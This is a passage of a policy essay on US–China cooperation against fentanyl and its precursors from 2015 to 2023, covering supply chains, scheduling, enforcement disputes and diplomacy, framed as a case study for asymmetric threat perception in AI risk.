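# US–China cooperation on fentanyl precursors and what unequal threat perception means for AI risk

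## The fentanyl supply chain and why the two governments see it differently

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, a painkiller that acts on the same receptors as morphine and heroin. Doctors have used it for surgery and severe pain since the 1960s. In 2016 it became the leading cause of overdose deaths in the United States. Most of the chemicals that traffickers use to make it come from China, where few people misuse it, according to the official account. American presidents have therefore spent about a decade asking the Chinese government to police Chinese companies to protect drug users in the United States. The Chinese government has agreed to do so, later stopped cooperating, and then agreed again.

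The 2023 summit that revived drug cooperation also produced an agreement to hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a line of communication for serious AI incidents. With AI too, one government may want protection from a danger that the other ranks lower, and the fentanyl case provides years of evidence on how such requests turn out.

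### Why small quantities matter

Fentanyl is about 100 times as potent as morphine. Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order, the White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, puts a lethal dose at two milligrams, equivalent to 10 to 15 grains of table salt. Regular opioid users tolerate more, so the figure is only a rough guide. At that dose, one kilogram contains half a million potentially lethal doses.

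The same arithmetic applies to precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make the drug. Mishra (2026), writing for the UN's news service, reported that in March 2025 authorities blocked three tons of a single fentanyl precursor. Traffickers could have turned it into an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl, or 700 million to 1.6 billion doses. China's licensed drug makers produced about 85 kilograms of all medical fentanyl-type drugs in 2023, according to *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), an official policy paper from China's State Council Information Office. Even the low estimate for the blocked shipment is about sixteen times that amount.

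### From chemical sellers to users, and back to China

In *Illicit Synthetic Drugs* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructs the trade from agency reports, court cases and undercover enquiries. The trade begins with chemical companies in China that advertise on e-commerce sites and social media. Their listings promise discreet delivery or guaranteed customs clearance, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) considers these promises a signal to traffickers. GAO's investigators wrote to such companies under false names but did not confirm that any of them sold what they listed.

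Mexican criminal organisations buy from these companies either directly or through US reshipping firms or independent brokers. Buyers and sellers both hide behind front companies, and buyers pay by electronic transfer or in cryptocurrency. Most fentanyl precursors reach Mexico by air cargo or post, often under false labels or mixed in with legitimate goods, and some pass through the United States on the way. US intelligence agencies named both China and India as sources in their March 2026 threat assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

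In Mexico the cartels run or oversee clandestine laboratories, some in the open countryside and some in city apartments. They press part of the output into counterfeit prescription pills, using machines and moulds that mainly Chinese companies sell online. Then drivers take it north. More than 90 percent of the fentanyl that US officers intercept turns up at official border crossings, where the cartels rely mostly on vehicles with American citizens at the wheel. Past the border, American trafficking groups buy wholesale, often mix in other drugs, and sell to users in person or over social media and messaging apps. Some of those users believe they are taking a genuine pill. (The Mexican stage is fairly new. Before China controlled all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, Chinese sellers shipped the finished product.)

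Chinese networks launder drug proceeds for the cartels. Cartels accumulate large sums of dollar bills in American cities, but since 2010 Mexico has limited the dollar cash its banks may accept. Chinese citizens may convert only about $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and many want more. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, described how the networks meet both needs. A member in the United States takes the cartel's cash, and a partner in Mexico pays the cartel the same value in pesos, less a small fee. The network then sells the dollars to a Chinese customer, who pays by transfer between two accounts inside China, so no money has to cross a border. Because the Chinese customer pays a high rate, the network can charge the cartels less than rival launderers do. Justice Department officials told GAO that the networks may spend the money they receive in China on goods for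 export to Mexico, including precursors.

These networks break both Chinese and American law. Beijing has its own reason to pursue them, because they enable capital flight, but it has no equally direct reason to pursue most of the chemical sellers.

### Control lists and what they miss

Governments control drugs by scheduling them, which means placing them on a legal list so that making, selling or exporting them without permission is an offence. Fentanyl has been on the UN's list since 1964, and a 1988 UN convention extended the system to precursors.

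Placing a fentanyl precursor under international control involves two bodies. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of independent experts, assesses the chemical and recommends controls. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which consists of UN member states, decides whether to adopt them. In 2024 the Commission adopted the Board's recommendation to control two more fentanyl precursors (INCB, 2025). National governments must then change their own lists, which China did not do until July 2025. By May 2026 seven fentanyl precursors were under international control.

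Once China has scheduled a precursor, an exporter needs a permit. The Ministry of Public Security first asks the importing country's authorities, through an INCB online system, whether the transaction is lawful, and the Ministry of Commerce issues the permit only after they confirm that it is. Authorities used the same system to stop the three tons in March 2025. But China's State Council Information Office also reported that Chinese companies had never applied to export any of the five fentanyl precursors then on China's list. The office presents this under the heading of strict supervision, though it fits at least as well with traffickers avoiding the permit system by ordering a different chemical.

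Usually they can. A non-scheduled chemical is one on no drug-control list, which a company can sell legally even if traffickers use it. In its report on precursors for 2024, the INCB counted 147 different chemicals in more than 500 incidents that came in through its intelligence-sharing platform. Fewer than 15 percent of the 147 were under international control. (The count covers all illicit drugs, so the share for fentanyl alone could differ.)

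The drugs themselves pose a similar problem. By April 2026 the INCB knew of 183 fentanyl-type substances with no legitimate use, and laboratories could create thousands. Governments can respond with class-wide scheduling, which controls a whole family of substances by a general definition instead of naming each one. Precursors are harder to control this way because many have lawful uses, which GAO says include cosmetics, perfumes and cleaning agents. The INCB keeps a surveillance list for chemicals outside the control lists and recommends steps to governments and companies, but its recommendations do not make sales illegal.

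As a result, when a control takes effect, producers switch to an uncontrolled chemical or to a supplier in another country. The DEA has found that some Chinese suppliers are growing wary of controlled precursors and offering a wider range of alternatives. Washington therefore needs more than a single ban from Beijing. It needs Chinese officials to monitor a lawful industry for years and to act against companies whose products may be legal when they ship them.

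### What asymmetric threat perception covers

Asymmetric threat perception means that one government sees a danger as urgent while the government whose action it needs does not. Fentanyl looks like a textbook case, but the term can lump together four different things, only one of which is about the danger itself.

The harm from fentanyl is unequal, since more people die in the United States than in China. The priority each government gives the problem can also differ, because governments do not rank dangers by deaths alone. The governments can also disagree about who is responsible. Beijing could accept every American death figure and still hold that the solution is for the United States to treat addiction. Finally, the burden of acting can be unequal, since inspections fall on Chinese companies and officials while most of the lives they might save are American.

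These explanations call for different remedies. Better data might help if Beijing underrated the harm, but it will not settle a dispute over blame or sway a local official who stands to lose tax revenue.

### How Washington ranks the threat

Nobody disputes the harm in the United States. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed 37,393 people there in 2025, according to provisional figures that the Congressional Research Service cites. That is about half the peak.

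Washington's emergency declarations show the priority it gives to opioids. Trump declared a public health emergency over them in 2017 and again in 2025, according to the Peking University scholar Zha in *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations*. On 1 February 2025, Trump also expanded the national emergency declared that January to cover the Chinese government's alleged failure to stop precursor suppliers and money launderers, and used it as the legal ground for a tariff. While a public health emergency concerns Americans who need treatment, the expanded national emergency made Beijing's conduct part of the threat.

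The order of 15 December 2025 went further and designated "illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals" as weapons of mass destruction. Trump called the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and raised the possibility of large-scale terrorist attacks. There is a loose precedent from 2002, when Russian forces pumped a gas, probably related to fentanyl, into a Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels had seized, and more than 100 people died. But as PolitiFact pointed out, the order deals mainly with trafficking. It gives instructions on prosecutions, financial penalties, possible military support for law enforcement, updated plans for chemical incidents, and the use of weapons-proliferation intelligence against smugglers. It blames cartels and never mentions China, although designating precursors plainly affects Chinese sellers.

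The designation is better evidence that Washington ranks fentanyl as a high priority than that it expects an attack. Deaths had been falling since 2023, so the official language grew more severe while the harm declined. The difference in harm between the two countries therefore cannot fully explain the harsher language.

### How Beijing ranks it

China's drug problem looks different in its official figures. *China warns of rising abuse of non-scheduled addictive substances* (Yang, 2026) summarises the government's annual drug report for 2025. China had 658,000 registered drug users at the end of that year, including 296,000 who used methamphetamine and 178,000 who used opioids. The summary gives no separate figure for fentanyl. The authorities were alarmed by laughing gas and tiletamine, a veterinary anaesthetic, which together accounted for more than half of the 92,000 cases involving addictive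 substances that were not on any control list. The previous year's report addressed fentanyl directly. According to China Daily, it said that China had seen no serious fentanyl abuse and that the national laboratory had found no evidence of large-scale use in tests of urban wastewater and drug users' hair.

The register figures may be too low, because they count only people whom the authorities have identified. Zha, who argues that China does have a synthetic-opioid problem of its own, found almost no statistics on fentanyl misuse. A rare exception was a record of fourteen cases among Beijing drug users between 2005 and 2009. He suggests that the counting lapsed when responsibility moved from one agency to another. He also cites a study of 341 closed criminal cases from 2012 to 2017 in which fentanyl-type drugs were one of three main groups. The study is decent evidence of illicit manufacture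 and trafficking in China, but not of mass use. China's wastewater network tests for only six fentanyl-type substances, but it covers nearly 5,000 treatment plants in 365 cities and ought to pick up an epidemic on the American scale. Fentanyl almost certainly does less harm in China than in the United States, though the exact number of users in China is unknown.

China cares about drugs even though it gives fentanyl a low ranking. It lost the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 to Britain, and a second war, from 1856 to 1860, to Britain and France. Opium was at the centre of the first war, and official Chinese history treats the two defeats as the start of a century of national humiliation. The 2025 policy paper alludes to this history without naming the wars when it describes narcotics as having caused "wounds that are still keenly felt by the people". The memory supports a severe line on drugs at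 home, and it probably also makes an American charge that China is poisoning another nation unusually offensive.

In the same paper, the State Council Information Office calls the harm from fentanyl-type drugs in China "limited" and describes the 2019 controls as a precaution and a response to international concern. Beijing thus acknowledges the danger but sees it as mostly outside China.

### Who is responsible, and who pays

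The Chinese government holds that American demand is the root of the crisis. The policy paper says this diplomatically, arguing that controlling substances and cutting supply cannot solve the problem by themselves and that governments should reduce demand at the same time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the White Paper* (2025) is blunter, accusing Washington of "smearing and scapegoating China". On this view, Chinese help is a favour, and that framing persists even when relations improve. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026), a report on a successful joint police case, a Chinese drug-policy expert spoke of China's commitment to "helping the United States address the fentanyl crisis".

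Much of the argument is sound, and some American specialists accept it. Liu (2026), in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, told a House subcommittee that China did not cause the crisis, whose roots include American demand, a legacy of overprescription and gaps in treatment. Liu also cited the State Department's statement that it has no evidence of Beijing deliberately directing illicit drugs to the United States. But demand explains why Americans sought opioids better than it explains why the opioids became so deadly. In congressional testimony published by Brookings (2023), Vanda Felbab-Brown noted that overdose deaths climbed significantly after 2012, when synthetic opioids from China began to meet that demand. Liu calls China an "upstream enabler", which implies that it has a duty to police its own chemical trade even though it did not cause the crisis.

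The burden of that duty falls within China. Felbab-Brown's Brookings testimony describes local officials who hesitate to confront the chemical and pharmaceutical industry because their promotion depends on the jobs and growth it provides. The industry earns very little from the fentanyl trade, so large companies have little interest in protecting it, but they resist oversight of everything else they make. Beijing has tried, at least on paper, to change officials' incentives. The State Council Information Office lists reprimands, public exposure and further penalties for those who neglect synthetic-drug threats in their area. Writing in March 2023, while cooperation was suspended, Felbab-Brown judged that outsiders could see little of how China enforced its fentanyl rules and that enforcement probably remained limited.

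## 2015 to 2019: how China came to control all fentanyl-type drugs

Despite these disincentives, China controlled more and more fentanyl-type drugs from 2015. At first it listed each one by name. In 2019 it switched to controlling the whole class, as American officials had long wanted.

### One substance at a time

On 1 October 2015 China banned 116 new psychoactive substances, most of them unrelated to opioids. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime notice *China announces controls over 116 New Psychoactive Substances* (2015), they included 39 synthetic cannabinoids, 26 stimulants called cathinones and 23 phenethylamines, a group of stimulants and hallucinogens. The list also included a few relatives of fentanyl, among them acetylfentanyl and butyrylfentanyl.

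American drug users noticed at once. Papsun, Kacinko and colleagues (2017), in *The Chinese Influence on the Novel Psychoactive Substances (NPS) Movement*, describe web forums where users listed what had disappeared and recommended substitutes. The stimulant alpha-PVP made up 34.7 percent of positive results in toxicology screening for such drugs in 2015. In the 2016 results available to them, it turned up only seven times in nearly 400 cases.

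Sellers could get around China's 2015 ban by altering a banned molecule. Furanyl fentanyl differs from the newly banned acetylfentanyl and butyrylfentanyl in one part of the molecule, and the ban did not cover it. The earliest known reports of it date from November or December 2015, a month or two after the ban. Papsun and colleagues think the ban may have contributed to its rise, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

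China banned furanyl fentanyl on 1 March 2017, when it was already spreading fast. *China carfentanil ban a 'game-changer' for opioid epidemic* (Kinetz, 2017) reported that DEA laboratories had identified 44 samples in the last three months of 2016, about three times as many as in the previous quarter. The ban also covered two other related drugs and carfentanil, an elephant tranquilliser that had caused hundreds of overdoses in North America the previous summer. Chinese officials completed the review in four months, when nine was common, but sellers still had time to adjust. On the day of the announcement, two weeks before the ban took effect, Kinetz's news agency, the Associated Press, quickly obtained five offers to export furanyl fentanyl to the United States. One seller urged customers to order before 1 March. Some were also promoting U-47700, a different kind of opioid that stayed legal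 in China until July.

Bans of this kind worked against the drugs they listed. In June 2017 the DEA's attaché in Beijing, Justin Schoeman, told a Chinese press conference that they had "a huge impact on seizures and availability in the U.S.", according to Medical Xpress. He added that a Chinese ban made joint investigations possible, because police could follow a package from the sender in China to the buyer in America.

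China treated precursors in the same way. UN member states began to put fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, and at the end of that year China announced it would schedule two of them from 1 February 2018. The DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals* (2018) credits regular exchanges of data and drug samples between the agency and Chinese officials.

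By April 2019 China had listed 25 variants of fentanyl, a small part of the thousands that laboratories could create.

### What Washington asked for

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping discussed drugs in Hangzhou in September 2016, before the G20 summit. Their governments reported the result differently. The White House's *Readout of the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2016) described a commitment to closer counternarcotics cooperation, "including on fentanyl precursors". China's account, published as Xinhua's *Chinese Outcome List of the Meeting Between the Chinese and U.S. Presidents* (2016), has 35 items. Drugs appear at the end of the fifteenth, after the return of fugitives and the recovery of criminal assets, in a promise to exchange lists of controlled synthetic drugs. The next item is entirely about corruption suspects who have fled abroad and their money. Beijing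 evidently wanted help from American law enforcement too, and fentanyl was not the most important part of the exchange.

Wee (2018) wrote in *Trump says China will curtail fentanyl. The U.S. has heard that before* that the Chinese government never specified what it would do after Hangzhou and that its follow-up was "patchy at best". That seems a little harsh, since China began its unusually quick review of carfentanil in October 2016, the month after the meeting. But it kept banning substances one at a time, which was the main problem.

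Time reported that Donald Trump promised in October 2017 to raise Chinese fentanyl with Xi as a top priority. By then, American officials were trying to get China to control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, and they also wanted broader controls on precursors. Conduit Street's *China bans all fentanyl variants to help stem tide of drugs* (2019) reports that Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative, was among those who pressed for class-wide control. His involvement is notable because his main business with Beijing was the trade war.

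In her Brookings testimony, Felbab-Brown reports that American officials and outside experts considered class-wide control a significant request of China, which had to pass new laws to grant it. Beijing's public response was discouraging. In June 2018 Liu Yuejin, deputy head of China's National Narcotics Control Commission, told Washington to reduce its "huge demand" for fentanyl. He also argued that laboratories in the United States and Europe had designed most new psychoactive substances, CNN (2018) reported.

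### Xi's undertaking in Buenos Aires

Less than six months later, Xi agreed at a dinner with Trump in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, at the end of another G20 summit. The White House announced afterwards that Xi, "in a wonderful humanitarian gesture", would designate fentanyl as a controlled substance, and that people who sold it to the United States would face China's maximum penalty.

Taken literally, this was no concession, since China already controlled fentanyl. The Chinese Foreign Ministry described the change more precisely, saying that China had decided to schedule "the entire category of fentanyl-type substances" and would start revising its laws and regulations, according to a CNN report that WPTV carried under the title *China agrees to make fentanyl a controlled substance after talks with US*.

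China wanted relief from tariffs in return. The White House announced the fentanyl undertaking and a tariff truce in the same statement. Trump agreed to leave the tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods at 10 percent on 1 January 2019 instead of raising it to 25 percent. The two governments would negotiate for 90 days over technology transfer, intellectual property and other disputes, and the higher rate would apply if they failed to agree. China also promised to buy a "very substantial" amount of American products, and Xi offered to reconsider a merger between the chipmakers Qualcomm and NXP that China had not approved.

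The statement does not make either the drug promise or the truce conditional on the other. Still, this looks like issue linkage, in which a government makes cooperation on one matter depend on concessions or good relations in another. Agence France-Presse reported in BSS's *China lists fentanyl as controlled substance in US gesture* (2019) that fentanyl had figured in the trade talks. Beijing also gave up less by making the promise than it would have by making the structural economic changes Washington was demanding. The promise gave Trump something to announce at home, while China gained a delay in the tariff increase. But no one has published a record of the dinner that would show whether either leader presented this as an exchange.

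China announced the rule four months later, though some specialists had expected little to follow. John Collins, a drug-policy researcher at the London School of Economics, had told Wee that the earlier announcement was "in many ways all theater from the White House".

### How the general definition works

Three Chinese agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security, announced the class-wide rule on 1 April 2019, and it took effect on 1 May. They added "fentanyl-related substances" to an existing list of drugs without medical use. Variants that China had already scheduled stayed on their original lists, so hospitals could keep using the four fentanyl-type medicines under the older rules.

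The definition lists four kinds of change to the structure of fentanyl. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl in one or more of these ways, according to UNODC's *Announcement to place all fentanyl-related substances under national control* (2019). The definition covers the substance even if no one has sold it before or shown that it is dangerous. The equivalent American order lists five kinds of change. American officials still consider the Chinese definition slightly broader and say that it covers some precursors, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). The Chinese definition therefore met only part of the American request on precursors.

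Under the old system, Chinese companies could legally sell a new drug until officials had discovered it, identified it, reviewed it and added it to the list. The general definition makes a new variant illegal before anyone has invented it, so sellers have to make sure that a product falls outside the definition before putting it on the market. Liu said the rule would stop people from evading punishment by "simply modifying one or several atoms" (Mcneil and Kinetz, 2019, *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs as controlled substance*).

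A class-wide rule also makes cases easier to prove. Without one, according to GAO, American prosecutors who find an unlisted variant must rely on a 1986 law on drug analogues. They have to persuade a jury that both the variant's chemical structure and its effect on the mind are substantially similar to those of a controlled drug, and the defence can call its own experts to argue the opposite. With a class-wide rule, prosecutors don't have to prove that a variant acts like fentanyl. Justice Department officials told GAO that under the 1986 law the government had won two cases over one non-fentanyl substance and lost a third over the same substance. Some prosecutors avoid using the law when they can.

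The main objection to such rules is that a definition based on structure covers substances nobody has tested, some of which may be harmless or even useful. Civil rights groups told GAO that people could receive long sentences over a substance that has no effect on the body, or one that blocks the effects of other opioids. Scientists complained of delays in getting permission for research. These objections help to explain why few countries had adopted a class-wide rule for fentanyl. In 2023, Felbab-Brown could name only one other major country with such a rule, the United States, where it was still temporary.

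Chinese officials have emphasized this step. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Comment on Counternarcotics* (2024), a Chinese spokesperson called China the first country to control fentanyl-type drugs as a class. This is true only of permanent rules, because the DEA had issued its temporary order on 6 February 2018, more than a year before China's announcement.

### Direct shipments fell before the rule

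According to DEA figures cited by the Congressional Research Service, 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017 came from China. Since 2019 they have detected almost none arriving directly from China. The Congressional Research Service and many American officials credit the class-wide rule with the change. The customs records that GAO analysed also show the fall, but they give reason to doubt that the rule caused it.

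| Period | Customs seizures of fentanyl and its variants from China | Controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 76 | China announces controls on two precursors |
| January 2018 | 45 | |
| February 2018 | 55 | Precursor controls and the American class-wide order take effect |
| May 2018 | 3 | |
| October 2019 to July 2020 | 10 in ten months | Chinese class-wide rule in force since May 2019 |

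Seizures had almost stopped a full year before the Chinese rule took effect. Customs officers seized more than 116 kilograms from direct Chinese shipments in fiscal year 2017 and less than 200 grams in fiscal year 2019, which began seven months before the rule. Even the ten seizures in the last row are an overcount, because four were of substances with no biological activity and three dated from 2017 but reached the database late.

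GAO could not separate the causes. American officials suggested that traffickers had stopped in anticipation of the Chinese rule. That explanation fits the dates poorly, because seizures had already fallen to three a month by May 2018 and Xi did not make his commitment until December. American measures fit the timing better, though not perfectly. The largest monthly drop came in January 2018, before the DEA's class-wide order in February, but after the order seizures fell from 55 in February to three in May. Nearly all the seizures from China were of mail and express parcels, and White House drug officials said that traffickers changed their routes after the government publicised better mail screening. Mexican groups had also begun to import more precursors and make the drug themselves, and total seizures at the American border rose.

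All of these figures count only the shipments that officers found. But a fall from dozens of seizures a month to about one is too large to attribute to luck or a change in effort, especially since screening was improving.

The Chinese rule probably did more to keep the direct trade from coming back than to end it. It may also have helped curb the invention of new variants. The DEA identified 26 new variants between 2016 and January 2018, but only 12 in the next two and a half years. The later ones were also much rarer. American laboratories reported acryl fentanyl, one of the earlier group, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12 later variants. DEA officials believe the American and Chinese class-wide rules worked in combination, although GAO did not test this. If they are right, the rules had largely ended the substitution of one finished drug for another,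 which had defeated the earlier bans.

Chinese officials describe the results in similar terms. In September 2019 Liu said there had been no fentanyl smuggling cases between the two countries since May, Nikkei Asian Review reported. Wu Tingfang, a senior Ministry of Public Security official, said in 2025 that China had received no foreign reports of seized fentanyl-type drugs of Chinese origin since the rule (Wang, 2025, *China's tightened drug control measures bring major results*).

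### The Hebei case

American officials wanted prosecutions as well as a rule. Two days after the announcement, Jim Carroll, director of the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), called it "critical" that China also crack down on producers (*Statement by Director of National Drug Control Policy James Carroll*, 2019). In September 2019 Carroll went to Beijing and obtained promises of regular police meetings, faster responses to leads, better tracking of postal shipments and joint investigations.

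The best-known result came on 7 November, when a court in Xingtai, in the northern province of Hebei, sentenced nine people for trafficking fentanyl. The case began in 2017 with a tip from the US Department of Homeland Security about an online seller using the name Diana. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), Chinese police traced the seller to a ring that ran a secret laboratory and shipped drugs to the United States and other countries, and they arrested more than 20 people. They seized 11.9 kilograms of fentanyl, according to DW's *China jails Fentanyl smugglers after US tip* (2019). At two milligrams a dose, that is almost six million potentially lethal doses.

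The court gave Liu Yong, the head of the ring, a death sentence with a two-year reprieve. Chinese courts almost always commute such sentences to life imprisonment (paNOW, *China sentences fentanyl traffickers after US tip about ring*, 2019). Two other defendants received life sentences, and the remaining six received terms of six months to ten years.

Yu Haibin, a senior Chinese drug official, called it the first successful joint investigation of its kind. Carroll's office, ONDCP, presented the verdict as "a direct result of President Trump's strong leadership" and a step towards fulfilling Xi's pledge. That is doubtful, because police had begun the case more than a year before Buenos Aires and did not need the class-wide rule to prosecute people for fentanyl itself, which was already illegal. The case is better evidence that the two police forces could work together when the Americans supplied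 a lead on an offence under Chinese law.

The two countries clashed when suspects had not clearly broken Chinese law. In 2017 and 2018 the US Justice Department indicted the alleged leaders of three opioid networks in China. At the April 2019 press conference, Liu Yuejin complained that the United States had brought the charges without telling China first, and said Chinese investigators had not found that the suspects had broken Chinese law. The new rule removed that obstacle for future sales of fentanyl variants, but the Hebei case did not become a model for later cases. An American embassy official told Fortune that China had not notified the United States of any fentanyl-related convictions since 2019, though there may have been some that China did not report (*China says US owes big thank you on fentanyl, urges talks*, 2025).

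### How China explained its decision

Chinese officials never presented the rule as an admission of fault. At the press conference in April 2019, Liu said that American accusations lacked evidence and that China "cannot be the main source" of the fentanyl in the United States. According to Dawn, he called the amount coming from China "extremely limited" and partly blamed American culture and a long tradition of abusing prescription medicines. When asked whether the rule had settled American concerns, he replied, "Resolved. All resolved." His denial conflicts with the American seizure figures for 2016 and 2017, though direct shipments were small by the time he spoke.

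Chinese officials and state media gave responsibility and history as the reasons for the controls. When China banned carfentanil in 2017, Yu told the Associated Press that the decision showed "China's attitude as a responsible big country". An article in the state magazine Beijing Review (2019) attributed the class-wide rule to China's past as a victim of opium and its sense of responsibility for global drug problems. By November 2024, after Trump had threatened new tariffs over fentanyl, the Foreign Ministry's tone was sharper. Its spokesperson said that fentanyl "is an issue for the US" and that China had helped "in the spirit of humanity".

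Felbab-Brown is sceptical of such language and argues that Beijing uses drug cooperation to get other things it wants. The class-wide rule fits her view well, because Xi agreed to it when Trump had a tariff truce to offer, but the earlier, narrower bans fit it less well. China banned its first large batch of substances in 2015 and carfentanil in early 2017, before the tariff dispute began, even though few people in China used fentanyl-type drugs. A better reputation and good working relations with the DEA seem to have been reason enough for individual bans.

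## 2019 to 2023: the trade moves to precursors and cooperation stops

China's class-wide rule covered fentanyl and its variants, but very few of the chemicals used to make them. Over the next four years, those chemicals became China's main contribution to the trade. American deaths from synthetic opioids kept climbing and, according to the Congressional Research Service, peaked at 77,695 in the twelve months to June 2023. By then, Beijing had suspended all cooperation on drugs with the United States.

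### How the trade moved

From May 2019, Chinese sellers could no longer stay within the law by inventing new variants of fentanyl, but they could still sell most of its ingredients legally because China controlled only two of the precursors.

Mexican cartels were eager to buy precursors. Mexican authorities were destroying the poppy fields that supplied the cartels' heroin, and fentanyl was cheaper to make and more profitable, according to *Illicit Fentanyl from China* (Greenwood and Fashola, 2021), a staff report for a commission that advises Congress. American customs officers seized more than 1,200 kilograms of fentanyl from Mexico in 2019, up from about 680 the year before. In March 2021 Matthew Donahue, a senior DEA official, said that Chinese traffickers had almost stopped making fentanyl variants and were concentrating on precursors.

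The shift to precursors had begun before the rule, but afterwards sellers changed which ingredients they offered. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese producers had developed at least four substitutes for the controlled precursors since the rule, and as of August 2021 China had banned none of them. American officials began to speak of "pre-precursors", chemicals one step further back in the supply chain, many of which have lawful uses. With each step back, the legitimate market is larger, so traffickers' orders are harder to spot and a ban would hurt more lawful buyers.

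Control lists were slow to catch up with the trade in precursors. UN member states put three more fentanyl precursors under international control in March 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, China had still not announced controls on them by that December. It did not schedule them until August 2024.

Many of the sellers were small. Liu, in *What Is China's Role in Combating the Illegal Fentanyl Trade?*, calls small Chinese chemical manufacturers "shadow suppliers" to Mexican laboratories. Felbab-Brown and Dews (2024), in *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, describe networks that sometimes consist of one family and a few associates. The big Chinese crime syndicates seem to have stayed out, because precursors earn so little. Beijing therefore had to police many small companies, and the journalist Ben Westhoff told the commission in 2019 that China's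 chemical regulators were understaffed and their rules confusing. American officials also worried that a crackdown would push more of the business to India.

### The dispute over chemicals on no list

In July 2022 Kemp Chester, a White House drug-policy adviser, told the Senate that Washington had asked China to work jointly on unregulated chemicals that deserved closer scrutiny, to label chemical and equipment shipments properly, and to have exporters check their customers. He called these "things we should expect of any responsible country". Customer checks, usually known as "know your customer" rules, require a company to establish who is buying before it ships. According to *U.S. Efforts in Disrupting the Illicit Fentanyl Trade* (Realuyo, 2024), a State Department official told the Senate in February 2023 that the aim was for precursors to be sold only to customers with legitimate needs.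 A cartel's front company might fail such a check even when the chemical it wanted was legal.

Qin Gang, China's ambassador in Washington, rejected customer checks in a Newsweek interview that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) summarised and reprinted. He argued that uncontrolled chemicals have many lawful uses and that "you cannot ban steel just because you ban firearms". He said that the checks went far beyond China's UN obligations, that importers and their governments were responsible for how goods were used, and that an exporter could not verify a client in another country.

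The steel comparison is a good answer to a demand for a ban, but Chester did not ask for one. A steelmaker who knows that a customer makes illegal guns is in a different position from one who does not, and Washington was complaining about sellers who knew what their customers were making. In testimony published by the Brookings Institution (2024), Felbab-Brown said that some Chinese sellers advertised in Spanish and sent instructions for making the drug. She added that customer checks are now common worldwide and that Beijing avoids them because of the cost to its industry. When Qin cited UN obligations, China had not yet controlled the three precursors that UN members had listed six months earlier.

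The governments also disagreed about the facts. In September 2021 the Chinese embassy denied that Chinese precursors were reaching the United States through Mexico. As evidence, it said in a statement published as CGTN's *China promotes international cooperation in drug control* (2021) that China had found no *scheduled* precursors going to Mexico and that Mexico had reported none. Both claims could be true even if tons of non-scheduled chemicals were reaching Mexico. A year later Qin went further, saying that Washington had provided no evidence of Chinese chemicals flowing into Mexico for fentanyl production. Two months earlier, Chester had testified that American officials sent China information about precursor seizures in the Western Hemisphere so that it could hold those responsible to account.

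Beijing's main legal defence was that it could not punish the sale of a legal product. According to Felbab-Brown, Chinese officials said they could not prosecute cases involving non-scheduled substances because China had no law against material support for organised crime. She replied that China could pass one, or charge the sellers with conspiracy or fraud.

Her argument is strongest where sellers lied. American prosecutors later accused Chinese companies of mislabelling packages and falsifying customs forms, and a customs declaration can be false even when the chemical is legal. Chinese authorities also had milder options than prosecution, and in 2019 and 2020 they took down some websites that sold precursors to foreign criminal groups. An honestly labelled sale of a legal chemical is harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the seller knew what the buyer intended.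 Much of the evidence would be in Mexico or the United States, so Chinese police would have needed American help to get it.

So the legal obstacle was probably real for some sales and an excuse for others. Beijing could also have removed it by changing the law, as it had for the class-wide rule. The State Department still reported in 2025 that China had "in many instances" not acted against companies selling non-scheduled precursors, though it may have done so in a few cases.

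### The forensic institute

While this dispute was developing, Washington penalised part of the Chinese ministry it relied on for drug enforcement. On 22 May 2020 the Commerce Department announced that it would add the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for reasons unrelated to drugs. The department's *Commerce Department to Add Nine Chinese Entities Related to Human Rights Abuses* accused the institute and eight companies of complicity in the repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including mass detention and high-technology surveillance.

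The rule took effect on 5 June and required a licence for anyone sending the institute goods covered by American export controls. Officials would consider applications for a few categories of goods case by case and refuse the rest by default, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020).

China objected that the measure damaged work Washington wanted done. The embassy's 2021 statement said that the United States had blacklisted both the institute and the National Narcotics Laboratory, and that this had "seriously affected" the testing of fentanyl-type drugs. The first claim is inaccurate, at least on paper, because the rule lists two other names for the institute and neither is the laboratory's. The Congressional Research Service reports a narrower Chinese claim, that restrictions on the institute also affected the laboratory's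 work. That is plausible if the two shared equipment or purchasing, but the embassy gave no example of a test the laboratory could no longer run.

The political offence may have mattered as much as the equipment. The embassy said the listing had "greatly affected China's goodwill to help the US in fighting drugs". In August 2021 the Foreign Ministry told Reuters that "the U.S. cannot harm China's interests while expecting China to cooperate unconditionally" (Jorgic, 2021). When Washington took the institute off the list in November 2023, the State Department acknowledged that the listing had been an obstacle, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations*.

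### Contact dwindles

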